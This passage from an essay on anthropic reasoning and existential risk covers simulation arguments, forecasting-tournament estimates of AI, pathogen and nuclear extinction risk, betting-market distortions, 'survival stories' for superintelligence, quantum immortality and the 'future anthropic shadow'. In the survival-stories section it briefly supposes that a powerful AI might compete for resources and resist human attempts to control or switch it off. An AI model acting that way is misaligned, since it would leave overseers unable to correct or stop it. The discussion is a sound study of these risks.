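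Pereira grants that a simulation could hold more minds than the world outside if its computing power were devoted to them, but he expects these minds to have an impoverished existence without a detailed world. Bostrom replies that the simulators could fill in details whenever someone looked, as some computer games do, and edit the memories of anyone who noticed an error.

This also answers the astrophysicist Franco Vazza, who calculated in 2025 that simulating our universe would take a prohibitive amount of energy. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* likewise objects that his calculation does not address the premise of Bostrom's argument. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can reproduce the full structure of our universe. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that undecidable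 statements limit what we can know, but would rule out a simulation only if nature performed computations that no ordinary computer could, and nobody has shown that it does.

The mathematician and physicist David Wolpert has questioned the idea that simulations within simulations must get weaker. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), he found that endless chains of simulated universes are mathematically consistent, and that a universe could simulate the one simulating it. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) builds on a theorem that a program can run a copy of itself. That theorem does not require the copy to run as fast as the original, so Pereira's point about speed may still hold.

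Pereira has a better reply if we compare simulated people with superintelligences instead of with ordinary humans. Using the higher estimate of a brain's computing power, the planet-sized computer could run $10^{25}$ human minds at once. If it used only 0.1% of its power on them, it could run $10^{22}$, more than a trillion for every person now alive and plenty for Bostrom's argument. But superintelligences could still use the other 99.9%. If conscious experience grows in proportion to computing power, human minds would remain untypical under SSSSA, and Pereira's argument would still hold even with the simulations.

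### Simulations and catastrophe

Saad gives a 60% probability that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible in the next century if technological progress continues. If they do, he gives about a 75% chance that people will run at least thousands of them, for a combined probability of 45%. Even then, simulated people might not outnumber us, because his definition of a large simulation includes those with only tens of thousands of minds. A few thousand simulations of that size would add only tens of millions of people, compared with 117 billion past births.

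Saad argues that the doomsday and simulation arguments weaken each other. If civilizations usually die out before they can simulate people, the simulation argument fails, but our future looks bad. If we are simulated, our birth rank may be typical once we count our simulators and the people in their other simulations, so we have less reason to expect doom for minds like ours in general. A doomsday argument restricted to people in our own simulation would still apply. A third possibility is that advanced civilizations survive but choose not to simulate people. Saad thinks this would suggest that survivors tend to be cautious and well coordinated, since even small groups would eventually be able to afford to run simulations.

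A simulated humanity faces the added risk that somebody will turn the simulation off. Even a small yearly risk adds up over long periods, so Saad concludes that it weakens the case for prioritizing the far future. He lists possible triggers, including suffering, heavy use of computing power and the creation of a dangerous superintelligence. Past survival is evidence against a high constant risk, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the risk of a shutdown that only superintelligence would trigger. Bostrom expects that most simulated civilizations will never run simulations of their own, because their simulators will limit their computing or end those civilizations, though not necessarily the lives of the people in them.

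Saad's most unusual proposal is to influence such risks without causally affecting them. People could set up a fund to pay for "salvation simulations", in which minds like ours seem to be in danger but are immune to catastrophe. If we expect many of these simulations to exist, we should think it more likely that we are in one. Like the resolution of UN++, the fund gives people good news without making them safer if they are not simulated. If they relaxed their precautions because of the news, they might die before anyone ran the simulations.

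The assumptions in these arguments favor different futures.

| Assumption | Future it favors |
|---|---|
| SSSSA, with conscious superintelligences | Superintelligence is rare, or nobody builds it |
| SSSSA, with unconscious superintelligences | Ordinary humans, with or without unconscious machines |
| SSA, with only human-like minds in the class | Few more people like us, through extinction or replacement |
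| SSA with SIA, and no simulations | No shift for or against superintelligence |
| SSA with SIA, and many simulated histories | A superintelligent civilization exists, and we are probably in one of its simulations |

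## Forecasts and plans that assume survival

Ordinary forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, and adjust it for whatever has changed. They rarely ask whether we are typical of all minds. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast this way in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were experts on various dangers, and 89 were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

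One question was how likely a natural pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the teams usually put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters lowered this figure because of modern medicine. The median forecast was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biorisk experts.

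### Keeping score

Once people know the outcomes, they can check a forecaster's record. She is well calibrated if, for example, the events she gave a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A common way to score a single forecast is to square its error, so lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. If the true chance is 20%, that forecast scores 0.16 on average, and any other forecast does worse. A forecast of zero, for example, averages 0.20. A forecaster therefore expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes.

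Now suppose the event is human extinction, again with a true chance of 20%. If it happens, nobody will be left to record the 0.64. Anyone alive to keep score will give 0.04 to the forecaster who said 20% and a perfect score to the one who said zero. If a thousand planets ran the same contest, the survivors on about 800 of them would conclude that the people who denied the danger were the better forecasters.

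### What a betting price leaves out

Betting markets have the same fault, even on questions that do not mention extinction. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it arrives, a 40% chance of killing everyone by the end of that year. Of 100 possible worlds, 50 have no superintelligence, 30 have superintelligence and are still inhabited, and 20 have no one left alive. A contract pays one dollar at the end of 2040 if superintelligence exists. Bettors can collect only in the 80 inhabited worlds, and the contract wins in 30 of those, or 37.5%.

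If we ignore interest, a trader who wants money she can spend will therefore pay no more than 37.5 cents, even if she is certain that the probability is 50%. In general, if superintelligence has a probability p of arriving and a probability d of then killing everyone, the contract is worth

$$m = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.2} = 0.375$$

Ćirković and colleagues used this formula for eruptions in survivors' records. Thomas objected to correcting those records because survival is itself evidence about how often eruptions occur. That objection doesn't apply here because traders set the price before anyone knows whether we will survive, and they deliberately leave out the worlds where they would be dead.

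But a reader can recover p from the price only if she knows what traders believe about d. A price of 37.5 cents is consistent with a harmless superintelligence that has a 37.5% chance of arriving, or with one that has an 86% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 90% chance of killing everyone. If traders in the original example learned that d was 90% instead of 40%, the price would fall to about 9 cents, and a casual reader would think superintelligence had become less likely. The distortion is smaller if the contract pays on arrival and the danger comes years later, because the winners then have time to spend their money.

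Two people who disagree about the chance of extinction can still bet on it if the optimist pays first. He gives the pessimist $100 now, and she repays a larger sum at the end of 2040 if they are both alive. If she puts the chance of extinction at 20%, she breaks even by repaying $125, and if he puts it at 1%, he breaks even at $101, so any sum in between suits them both. But this is also a loan for about 14 years. At 4% a year, interest alone would bring the repayment to about $173, so it affects the repayment far more than their disagreement does.

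Economists have tried to estimate AI risk from interest rates. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so they will lend only at a higher rate. A 20% risk spread over 14 years is about 1.6% a year, and if everybody believed in it, interest rates should be roughly 1.6 percentage points higher. This method doesn't depend on anyone collecting money after the catastrophe, because fear of it changes how people save today. But people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, so high rates could reflect either expectation. Low rates would suggest that investors expect neither catastrophe nor riches soon.

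This method can detect only large and early risks. A 1% risk spread over a century would add about 0.01 percentage points to interest rates, too little to distinguish from the effects of inflation and government borrowing. Low rates are also weak evidence of low risk if investors are poorly informed, for instance if few of them have thought about superintelligence.

### Scoring people before the outcome

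For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also make better short-range forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, warns that nobody knows whether they also make better forecasts about the distant future.

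The best fifth of scorers were less worried than the rest. Among superforecasters, their median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. Among AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3%, though the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. If the community is wrong about extinction, the people who best predict its mistaken forecasts still get the highest reciprocal scores.

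Another remedy is to ask about earlier events that people will survive to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions settled out of the tournament's 172. AI had advanced faster than most people expected. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

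This doesn't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute also found practically no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views on long-term risk. Earlier questions can be scored fairly, but the results don't yet show whose estimates of extinction to trust.

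A forecasting question can also focus on a particular cause or policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that risk would change if language models gained certain abilities or if certain safeguards were in place. Nearly everyone would survive such an epidemic, so someone could score these forecasts. Using them to estimate the risk of extinction would still require a theory of how often a large epidemic grows to kill everyone.

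### The tournament's estimates

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The medians for 2100 were as follows.

| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts on that danger | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts on that danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
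| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey that only seven biorisk experts completed. The nuclear figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the totals are from the institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*.

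Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction, leaving nobody to score the forecasts. The superforecasters' figures imply about one in six for AI, one in 54 for nuclear weapons and one in 80 for engineered pathogens. The biorisk experts' figures imply one in three for engineered pathogens. The two groups therefore disagree much more about whether an engineered plague would kill everybody than about whether there will be one.

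Surviving to 2100 would not settle the disagreement over AI, because it would favor the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to one. Debate did not settle it either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organizers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to converge. After four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). They suggest that people look for support for what they already believe when they have less reason to fear that events will embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

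Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. A commenter on the institute's announcement cited a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute staff member replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, but the tournament had not tested this.

Williams reports that a few participants used the doomsday argument to estimate how many people are still to be born. A forecast that looks like ordinary extrapolation may therefore already adjust for our birth rank. In that case, applying the doomsday argument to it would count that rank twice.

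Later surveys have mostly asked about smaller or nearer events. According to PAX sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, experts in a study published in 2024 gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and superforecasters gave a much lower chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For this smaller harm, the superforecasters' median was higher than the experts', at 70%.

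Expectations about when advanced AI will arrive have a limited effect on the extinction figures. Some of the superforecasters answered another survey after the tournament. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225% in the tournament. In the survey, it was 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labor, arrives by 2070. Someone who held both views could have given AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, a different panel of superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance this century, with a median arrival date of 2047 if it comes. The definitions of AGI differ, but even someone certain of AGI by 2070 would reach only 1% on the earlier figures. Most of the disagreement with the experts must therefore be about what happens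 after AGI arrives.

### Four ways to survive superintelligence

A planner can also suppose that humanity will survive and ask how. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) begins with a two-step argument for doom, in which AI becomes extremely powerful and then destroys humanity. The paper looks a few thousand years ahead and defines doom as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity survives if either step fails, and the paper describes two ways for each to fail.

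In a technical plateau, the science needed for superintelligence turns out to be too hard. But AI systems may speed up progress by helping to design better ones. Superintelligence also may not be necessary for doom, since millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons could be dangerous enough. A shortage of training data might delay progress for decades, but survival by this route would require a barrier that lasts for millennia.

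In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. People would have to agree that the danger is real, give up large profits, and trust their rivals to stop too. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could lead to such a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But small accidents persuade few people, and large ones are less likely to happen. No past ban of this kind has lasted a thousand years.

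Alignment means that powerful AI has no goal that would lead it to destroy us. A system interested only in obscure mathematics would qualify, even if it didn't care about us. But it would compete with us for energy and materials, and it might resist our attempts to control it. If it left the Earth, developers would go back to building something more useful to them.

Oversight means people reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy us. Each safeguard depends on something fallible, such as an inspector or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up. To have a 95% chance of lasting 2,000 years, we would have to keep the yearly risk below about 1 in 39,000. Developers who achieved that level of safety might then accept more risk to build something more powerful.

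Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Each percentage below is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones before it have failed. The probability of doom is the chance that all four fail.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
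| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"AI Survival Stories" considers the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable and concludes that the chance of doom is at least 5%. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance needs alignment or oversight to work in at least 75% of the remaining cases to keep the chance of doom to 5%. To reach the superforecasters' 0.38% with four equally reliable layers, each would have to succeed about 75% of the time, and the AI experts' 3% would require about 58%. But the tournament's questions ended in 2100, so if a superintelligence arrived in 2150 and destroyed humanity, that would count as survival in the tournament but as doom in the paper.

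The result also depends on how many layers one counts. A fifth layer with an even chance of success would halve every figure in the last column. The later layers are also easy to overrate. Oversight has to work on systems that are already misaligned, but people judging its chances may be picturing systems that cooperate.

### The stories' shares of survival

Suppose the four chances are 10%, 5%, 30% and 20%. The chance that every story fails is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 48%, which leaves about a 52% chance of survival.

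| Story | Chance if earlier stories fail | Share of all futures | Share of futures where we survive | Fall in doom if its chance rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10.0% | 19% | 5.3 points |
| Cultural plateau | 5% | 4.5% | 9% | 5.0 points |
| Alignment | 30% | 25.7% | 49% | 6.8 points |
| Oversight | 20% | 12.0% | 23% | 6.0 points |

If we survive, the most likely reason is that the machines were aligned. But how to divide a safety budget depends on how much it costs to raise the chance of each route to survival, not on how much survival each route accounts for. Alignment accounts for more than five times as much survival as a ban, but the last column shows that raising either chance by ten points lowers doom by a similar amount. The shares of survival therefore don't justify giving alignment about half the budget and a ban less than a tenth. The technical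 plateau accounts for a fifth of survival, yet safety spending can do almost nothing to make the science harder.

A measure that makes one survival story more likely can make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that treating AI systems as partners, and even giving them rights, could make peaceful coexistence more likely, but oversight requires people to monitor these systems and switch them off. Suppose a policy of partnership raises the chance of alignment from 30% to 40% but lowers the chance of oversight from 20% to 5%. The chance of doom then rises slightly, from 47.9% to 48.7%, even though the policy helps alignment, which accounts for half of the chance of survival.

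They describe a starker conflict over accidents. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system kills everyone ten years later. They recommend that people prepare to use accidents and near-accidents to argue for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives directly and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. A well-publicized near-accident might provide much of the same warning without destroying a city.

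### Biology and nanotechnology

Similar stories apply to the other two technologies. A pathogen has no goals, however, so in its version of the alignment story, the people who might make the pathogen take the place of the AI system.

| Story | Engineered biology | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | No pathogen can both reach everyone and kill everyone | Self-copying machines cannot get energy and materials fast enough to displace life |
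| Ban | Governments stop the most dangerous work, such as making mirror bacteria | Governments forbid machines that can copy themselves outside a sealed laboratory |
| Harmless aims or design | Nobody able to make such a pathogen wants to release it | Every self-copying machine needs a part that it cannot make or find in nature |
| Detection and defense | Monitoring, vaccines and isolation stop an outbreak in time | Monitors find stray machines and destroy them while they are few |

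The tournament's forecasters made arguments relevant to the biological stories, though they were mostly thinking of disasters smaller than extinction. They disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a virus that is both deadly and contagious. Williams reports that many saw little military value in biological weapons because an attacker cannot aim them. But a few pointed out that a state without nuclear weapons might want them as a deterrent, and that a group trying to kill everyone wouldn't need to aim. Several also thought creating a dangerous pathogen would be easier than defending against it.

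The story about human aims weakens as the technology gets easier to use. Suppose each group able to make an omnicidal pathogen has a one-in-10,000 chance of releasing it each year. The yearly risk of a release is then about 0.1% with ten such groups and about 9.5% with a thousand. So if the technical limit fails completely, this story will probably fail soon afterward, and a planner who treats the two as independent will overestimate our chance of survival.

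The argument that safe design will prevent catastrophe could be stronger for nanotechnology than for AI, because a nanomachine built without a vital part can't persuade anyone to supply it. But the argument has to hold for every designer, including one who wants to cause harm. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, but didn't estimate the risk from nanotechnology separately. Some mentioned tiny robots as a way AI might kill people, so the AI estimates may already include part of this risk.

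The dangers also interact. A superintelligence could design the pathogen or the machine, and a ban that binds only humans would not help against that. Cappelen and colleagues note that advanced AI could also make other catastrophes less likely, presumably by improving our defenses. A ban on AI would leave us to face engineered pathogens without that help, so someone planning to survive all three technologies cannot pick the best story for each one separately.

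### Planning only for the survivors

Assuming that we survive helps us think of ways to survive, but it is a poor guide to which precautions are worth taking. Suppose a new technology has a 50% chance of being harmless. If it isn't harmless, it has a 90% chance of killing everyone, which an expensive precaution would reduce to 50%. The table shows what happens in 100 such worlds without the precaution and in 100 with it.

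| | No precaution | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, and the technology was harmless | 50 | 50 |
| Alive, and the technology was dangerous | 5 | 25 |
| Everyone dead | 45 | 25 |
| Share of living worlds where the technology was harmless | 91% | 67% |

Someone who considers only the futures in which we survive ignores the third row. The precaution raises the chance of survival from 55% to 75%, but it seems needless in the 55 surviving worlds of the first column. People there survived without it, and in 91% of those worlds there was nothing to guard against. If survivors from all these worlds could compare their histories, they would even find that the technology was more often dangerous where people had taken the precaution, because the precaution had saved more of the endangered worlds.

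We could make the same mistake with the yearly device from the first section, because the longer we assume people survive it, the less dangerous it seems. A planner might also reason that if we are alive in a thousand years, superintelligent machines were probably aligned or never built, and so spend nothing on detecting dangerous ones. In the earlier example, that decision would eliminate the 12% of futures in which oversight saves us.

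Cappelen and colleagues suggest that planners should compare the chance of doom under each strategy. The nuclear study published in 2024 included a similar comparison, estimating how much nuclear-armed states could reduce the risk by introducing reviews of their protections against accidental launch. According to PAX sapiens, experts thought these reviews would lower the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and superforecasters thought 10%. If the experts' 5% risk by 2045 is right and they meant a relative reduction, the reviews would prevent a catastrophe in about one future out of 100. A government can weigh that against the cost of the reviews without assuming it will survive.

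It is right to assume survival when making some decisions. A woman saving for her retirement in 2041 can spend the money only if she is alive, and her savings will not affect whether superintelligence kills everyone. In the market example, she should plan as if superintelligence had a 37.5% chance of existing by then. When she votes on a law to make AI safer, she should use the 50% chance that superintelligence arrives and the 40% chance that it then kills everyone, because the law could save some of the 20 worlds that her retirement plan leaves out.

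## Claims that survival is assured and shows itself in advance

Some people think their own survival is certain, at least from their point of view. A few of them also expect to see signs of it already, in events that hold back dangerous technology. Someone who saves for 2041, by contrast, supposes that she will be alive then but doesn't think it certain.

### Quantum immortality

The claim that survival is certain comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. On this view, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each on its own branch of a constantly splitting universe. Suppose a device measures a particle and, depending on the result, either kills you instantly or does nothing. You die on one branch and live on the other. According to the idea known as quantum immortality, you should expect to find yourself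 alive however many times the device runs, because nobody can experience being dead.

The argument for quantum immortality needs assumptions beyond the physics. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, which defends the idea, considers only deaths that come at the moment of branching, before anyone can learn of them. Vacuum decay might kill like that, but most diseases and weapons don't. The argument also assumes that you continue as anyone whose mind carries on from yours. On a rival view, which the paper takes from the philosopher David Lewis, there were two people all along, exactly alike until the branching, and you may always have been the one who would die. *Forever and Again* treats quantum immortality as one case of a broader idea, which would also work in a single universe big enough to contain copies of you. It warns that none of this is a reason for suicide, since an attempt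 would probably leave the person badly injured and suffering.

Even people who accept many worlds disagree about quantum immortality. The physicist Max Tegmark accepts it, while the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Wallace and David Papineau reject it. Each branch has a weight, equal to the probability that ordinary quantum mechanics gives to that outcome. A believer in quantum immortality drops the branches where she dies and rescales the weights of the rest to add up to one. Carroll sees no reason to do this, because the branches where she dies are just as much in her future as the others. Papineau adds that people can reasonably care about things they will never experience, such as what happens to their garden after their death.

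*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that what will happen and what your surviving successors will experience are separate questions, and that physics doesn't settle which one a rational person should care about. It then describes a story in which people have run fusion reactors for over twenty years, although a well-tested theory predicts that the reactors should have destroyed everything by vacuum decay within five minutes. Scientists in the story conclude that they live on the rare branches that survive, and most people eventually stop worrying.

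Twenty years contain about two million five-minute periods. If the theory implied even a 50% chance of surviving each one, the chance of surviving them all would be less than one in $10^{600{,}000}$. By ordinary reasoning, anyone who survived that long and had even the slightest initial doubt about the theory should conclude that the reactors are safe. The story's scientists resist this conclusion only because they treat their survival as certain even if the theory is right, which means that no record of safe operation could ever count against the theory.

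*The map of quantum big world immortality* discusses another objection, by Jacques Mallah, that your "measure", roughly how much of you exists across all branches, falls whenever something kills you on most of them. Suppose you live about 80 years on nearly every branch, but a billion years on one branch in a trillion. Weighted by its share of branches, the long life adds about nine hours to your average lifespan, so nearly all your observer-moments belong to an ordinary human life. If the long life were counted without this weighting, it would be very surprising to find yourself under a hundred years old.

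### A digit of π and seven coins

Turchin and Miller (2025) ask what someone should believe if she accepts quantum immortality and also expects AI to kill everyone. The article follows a forum post in which Miller and Turchin describe a thought experiment. Before bed, you guess the tenth digit of π, which you don't know. While you sleep, somebody flips seven coins whose results depend on quantum events. You wake if your guess was right or if all seven coins land heads. Otherwise you die in your sleep. The chance that your guess is right is 1 in 10, and the chance that all the coins land heads is 1 in 128.

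Suppose 1,280 people do this, each with a separate guess and separate coins. About 128 guess right, and all of them wake. The coins save about nine of the 1,152 who guess wrong. Of the 137 people who wake, 128 guessed right, so

$$P(\text{right guess} \mid \text{awake}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{128}} \approx 93.4\%$$

Someone who doesn't believe in quantum immortality has no difficulty with this. Before going to sleep, she gives her guess a 10% chance of being right and herself an 11% chance of waking. Waking would be evidence for the guess and would raise her confidence in it to 93%.

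A believer can't reason this way, because she was already sure she would wake. If she will be 93% confident in the morning, she should be 93% confident the night before. She could then discover the digits of π by putting her life at risk instead of calculating them. To avoid that conclusion, she must stay at 10% after she wakes and believe that the coins probably saved her.

There is an argument for staying at 10%. The digit is the same on every branch, while the coins land differently on different branches. She therefore wakes on every branch if her guess is right, and on one in 128 if it is wrong. Each of the 1,280 sleepers wakes on some branch, and only 128 of them, or 10%, guessed right.

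The two answers differ because the second, 10%, gives every sleeper full weight, even if she is dead on 127 of her 128 branches. Miller and Turchin connect this to personal identity. You get 10% if you follow one person along her path and ignore how few of her branches she survives on, and 93% if you pool all the survivors and ask which of them you are.

In the morning, 93% is the more useful answer, because if everyone who wakes on a typical branch bets at even odds that her guess was right, 128 win and nine lose. A commenter on *Quantum Immortality*, another copy of the post, makes the same point by imagining that outsiders check the survivors' guesses. If they checked all the guesses the night before, they would find only 10% correct. Both figures are right, 10% before sleep and 93% after waking, and they look inconsistent only if one believes that waking was certain. Miller and Turchin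 list ignoring quantum immortality among the possible solutions but find it unsatisfactory. The experiment seems to be a good reason to accept that solution.

### Overstated danger or good luck

In the comparison with AI, a right guess stands for AI being less dangerous than people feared, and seven heads stand for humanity getting extremely lucky. With the same numbers, if we survive, there is a 93% chance that the danger was overstated and a 7% chance that we were lucky.

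Miller and Turchin suggest that this matters to anyone who cares about her reputation. By ordinary reasoning, if humanity survives, later generations will probably think the people who warned about AI were foolish. By the path argument, there is a 90% chance that luck will have saved us, and survivors may realize the warnings were right. The argument also matters to investors, because if the danger was real and we were lucky, AI probably became powerful quickly and shares in companies that depend on it did well. An investor who can spend her money only if humanity survives should use the 93% and 7%, for the same reason that the woman saving for retirement should use survivors' odds.

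The comparison is imperfect, as Miller and Turchin point out. People elsewhere in a large universe may repeat the experiment with other digits, so some guess right and others guess wrong. But if controlling AI is easy, it is presumably easy for every civilization. No real population of civilizations then contains both survivors for whom it was easy and survivors for whom it was hard, so nobody can check the 93% by counting them. To reach 93%, one has to either treat survival as evidence, as Thomas does, or adopt the self-indication assumption (SIA). Someone who uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and counts only survivors stays at 10%, by the same rule that produces the anthropic shadow.

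Even if quantum immortality is true, it also guarantees very little for humanity. You would go on having experiences on some branch, but you could be injured and alone there after an AI has killed everyone else.

### Failures at the Large Hadron Collider

Miller and Turchin favor "future anthropic shadow", the conjecture that our future survival makes us more likely to observe events now that help us survive. For example, a war over Taiwan might destroy the factories that make most advanced computer chips and so delay dangerous AI. Future anthropic shadow would affect the coins but not the digit. They also consider a "logical" version that would affect facts like the digit, in which we would find that AI is running into limits or is easier to control than expected.

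People had joked about something similar in 2008, when a mechanical failure stopped the Large Hadron Collider soon after it started up. The joke was that a working collider would have destroyed the Earth, leaving nobody to notice. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how many failures it would take before people considered this explanation seriously. A commenter, Z. M. Davis, calculated an answer by assuming odds of a billion to one against the collider being deadly and a one-in-five chance that a safe collider fails each time. Survivors of a deadly collider would always have seen it fail, so each failure favors the deadly hypothesis by five to one, and thirteen failures make it more likely than not.

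Another commenter, simon, found the mistake. The chance that a magnet breaks doesn't depend on what would happen if the machine worked.

| In 100 worlds that try once | Safe collider | Deadly collider |
|---|---|---|
| The collider fails | 20 | 20 |
| It works, and people are alive | 80 | 0 |
| It works, and everyone is dead | 0 | 80 |

Failure is equally common in both columns, so it is no evidence either way. Davis compared only the surviving worlds, where failure is five times as common if the collider is deadly. But survival is five times as common if the collider is safe, so the two factors cancel. A commenter on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* said that a device doesn't become more likely to be a bomb when it keeps breaking down.

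In *Search for Effect of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider* (2007), the physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya seriously suggested that the future can influence the past in a way that prevents machines from making large numbers of Higgs particles, which the collider was built to find. Their theory doesn't depend on observers surviving, because it doesn't require the machines to kill anyone. In *Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider; A Proposal* (2008), they speculated that the same influence had stopped the Superconducting Super Collider, a large American machine that Congress canceled partway through construction.

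They did propose a test, in which drawing a card would determine whether to restrict or close the collider. *Spooky Signals from the Future Telling Us to Cancel the LHC!* (2009) describes a version with a million cards. If only one card said "close", drawing it would be strong evidence of an influence from the future. Physics Today's *Does the Higgs boson not want to be found* quotes Nielsen's prediction that all machines that make Higgs particles would have bad luck. The collider later made many Higgs particles, and physicists announced the particle's discovery in 2012.

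### Karlin's prediction of a war or a plague

In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, the blogger Anatoly Karlin (2025) applies future anthropic shadow to world politics. He argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near, dangerous and hard to align, we should take seriously the possibility of a catastrophe by the early 2030s that delays AGI by years or decades without killing everyone. He considers the most likely forms to be a war between the United States and China over Taiwan and a bioterrorist attack linked to AI that turns people everywhere against the technology.

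Karlin thinks a conventional war would delay AGI by about five years, because it would wreck the supply chains for advanced chips and leave less money for research. To have this effect, the war would have to come before AI systems greatly speed up AI research. He thinks a nuclear war might delay AGI by several decades. He also sees earlier events as possible signs of the shadow, including Taiwan's unlikely rise to dominance in chipmaking. An early meeting between an American chip company and Taiwanese officials, for example, went badly partly because the visitor objected to soy sauce on his steak.

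By October 2026, neither catastrophe had happened. Karlin had cited a prediction market that gave a 12% chance of China invading Taiwan by the end of 2025, and China did not invade. AI was still advancing quickly and doing a growing share of AI research, so a conventional war would probably delay AGI less than he expected.

This is only weak evidence against him, because most of his period remains. He gives no overall probability, but suppose a believer expected an 80% chance of such a catastrophe between May 2025 and the end of 2031, while a skeptic expected 15%. If the risk is spread evenly, the lack of a catastrophe up to October 2026 favors the skeptic by about 1.4 to one. If none happens by the end of 2031, that ratio will rise to more than four to one.

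### Whether later people can change present odds

Karlin relies on the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA). Worlds that survive will contain far more observer-moments than worlds that die, so a random observer-moment probably belongs to a world that survives. But most of those observer-moments come after the danger, and we know that ours come before it.

Suppose AI will soon kill everyone unless there is a war, which has a 10% chance of happening. If the war happens, a thousand times as many people will live after it as would ever have lived without it. The probability we should give the war depends on which rule we use.

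| Rule | Probability of the war |
|---|---|
| SSA, class of everyone who ever lives | 0.01% |
| SSA, class of people alive now | 10% |
| SSA together with SIA | 10% |
| Random choice of a whole history, weighted by its population | 99% |

The first row is the doomsday argument, which here counts heavily against the war, the opposite of what Karlin needs. Applying SSSA to observer-moments has the same effect if people live equally long in both futures. Karlin links to Jessica Taylor's critique, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. Adding SIA cancels the shift, as it does in the doomsday argument.

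Only the last row produces a future anthropic shadow. Turchin suggests it in his part of the post with Miller. On this view, we would be more likely to find ourselves in a history with more people, and we wouldn't correct that probability after learning that we live early in it. Turchin admits that he and Miller haven't proved the idea and that it isn't clear how future observers could affect the present in this way.

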